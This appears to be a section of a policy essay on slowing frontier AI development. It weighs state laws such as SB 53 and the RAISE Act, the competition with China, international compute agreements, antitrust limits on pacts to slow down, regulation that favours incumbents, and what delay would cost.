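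SB 53 turns a company's own promises into legal duties but lets the company write and revise those promises. A company could still comply if its framework allows weaker safeguards when a rival has none. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which Anthropic earned about every six and a half minutes in October. Fines of this size are too small to deter a leading developer alone, though a public violation could lead to lawsuits and lost customers. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

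### Would rivals abroad gain?

A long pause by American companies alone could give China the lead. Moonshot's best public model was 93 days behind the best American one on 3 December, so a complete six-month pause would give Moonshot time to catch up if it kept its recent pace.

Smaller measures carry much less of this risk. Four weeks of testing would take less than a third of the 93 days, and a company can do some of it while continuing other research. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay only the new model's contribution to research, although these delays could add up over several generations. Chinese developers would also have fewer new American models to learn from, and chip controls limit how quickly they could overtake American companies. People in the industry disagree about those controls, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang has opposed Amodei on China and open models.

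Stronger measures would need an international agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the US and China that would halt dangerous advances while letting people keep using today's safe AI. Countries would limit the size of training runs and track AI chips to check that nobody exceeded the limit. Large data centres are hard to hide, as Epoch AI's satellite study of Horinger shows, but a better training method would be much harder to detect.

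The members would also have to monitor countries that stayed out, and smaller countries might hesitate to join because of the expense. The blog Continuations suggests a coarse but verifiable deal between the US and China, with other countries free to build more data centres for their own populations. China's government would have to agree. At least one Chinese company joined the Seoul pledge, but that is only slight evidence that the government might.

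### Competition law

An agreement between rivals to slow down could be illegal, because competition law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict output or innovation. A safety motive may not protect the companies. In 1978, the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing to limit competition on technology for cleaning diesel emissions.

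Trump's signature on the accord does not remove the legal risk, since the Supreme Court held in 1940 that informal government approval does not exempt competitors from antitrust law. Agreements on how to test models are legally much safer than agreements on when to release them, because common technical standards often help customers.

Companies can also act separately. Kaplan describes OpenAI's limits as ones each developer could adopt on its own, although a regulator might still suspect a hidden agreement if they all did so at the same time after private meetings. A law would be the most secure solution. Congress could impose a limit itself or exempt certain safety agreements, and companies may jointly lobby for either.

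### Rules that favour the leaders

Leading companies have an interest in rules that their smaller rivals can't afford. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but objects to letting him decide how to slow it. He questions whether the industry should police itself and points out that Anthropic is winning the race. A rule that kept companies in their current positions would therefore benefit Anthropic.

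The effect of a rule or commitment depends on its design. An audit that cost $10 million would be trivial for Anthropic but ruinous for a start-up with $20 million in the bank. California avoids much of this problem by applying its main duties only to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Setting the same capability limit for every company would help followers, who could catch up while the leader waited. A limit on how far each company could advance beyond its own latest model would instead protect the leader.

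Karpf's objection is therefore a good reason for governments to write the rules and independent evaluators to enforce them. It is a weaker argument against having rules at all, because without them the same few companies decide how much risk everyone else bears.

### The cost of delay

Slower progress could postpone medical treatments and other benefits. Amodei, who wants to slow down, believes AI could help cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. A delay of even a few months could be fatal for people who are ill now.

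That loss has to be weighed against the chance of a catastrophe, about which experts disagree enormously. A limit on new capabilities would also leave existing models available, and scientists and businesses have not yet found all their uses. A few weeks of extra testing for each model would lose little of the benefit, but a pause of several years would lose far more and makes sense only if the danger is large and the time would substantially reduce it.

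The financial cost could come sooner. Anthropic has committed to pay more than $450 billion for purchases and leases by the end of 2030, and its plans depend on rapid growth. Continuations expects that a slowdown would trigger a stock-market correction but argues that a managed correction now would be better than a larger one after companies have borrowed more. However, it is far from certain that governments could control a correction once it began. Announcing limits well in advance would at least let companies sign smaller contracts before the limits took effect.
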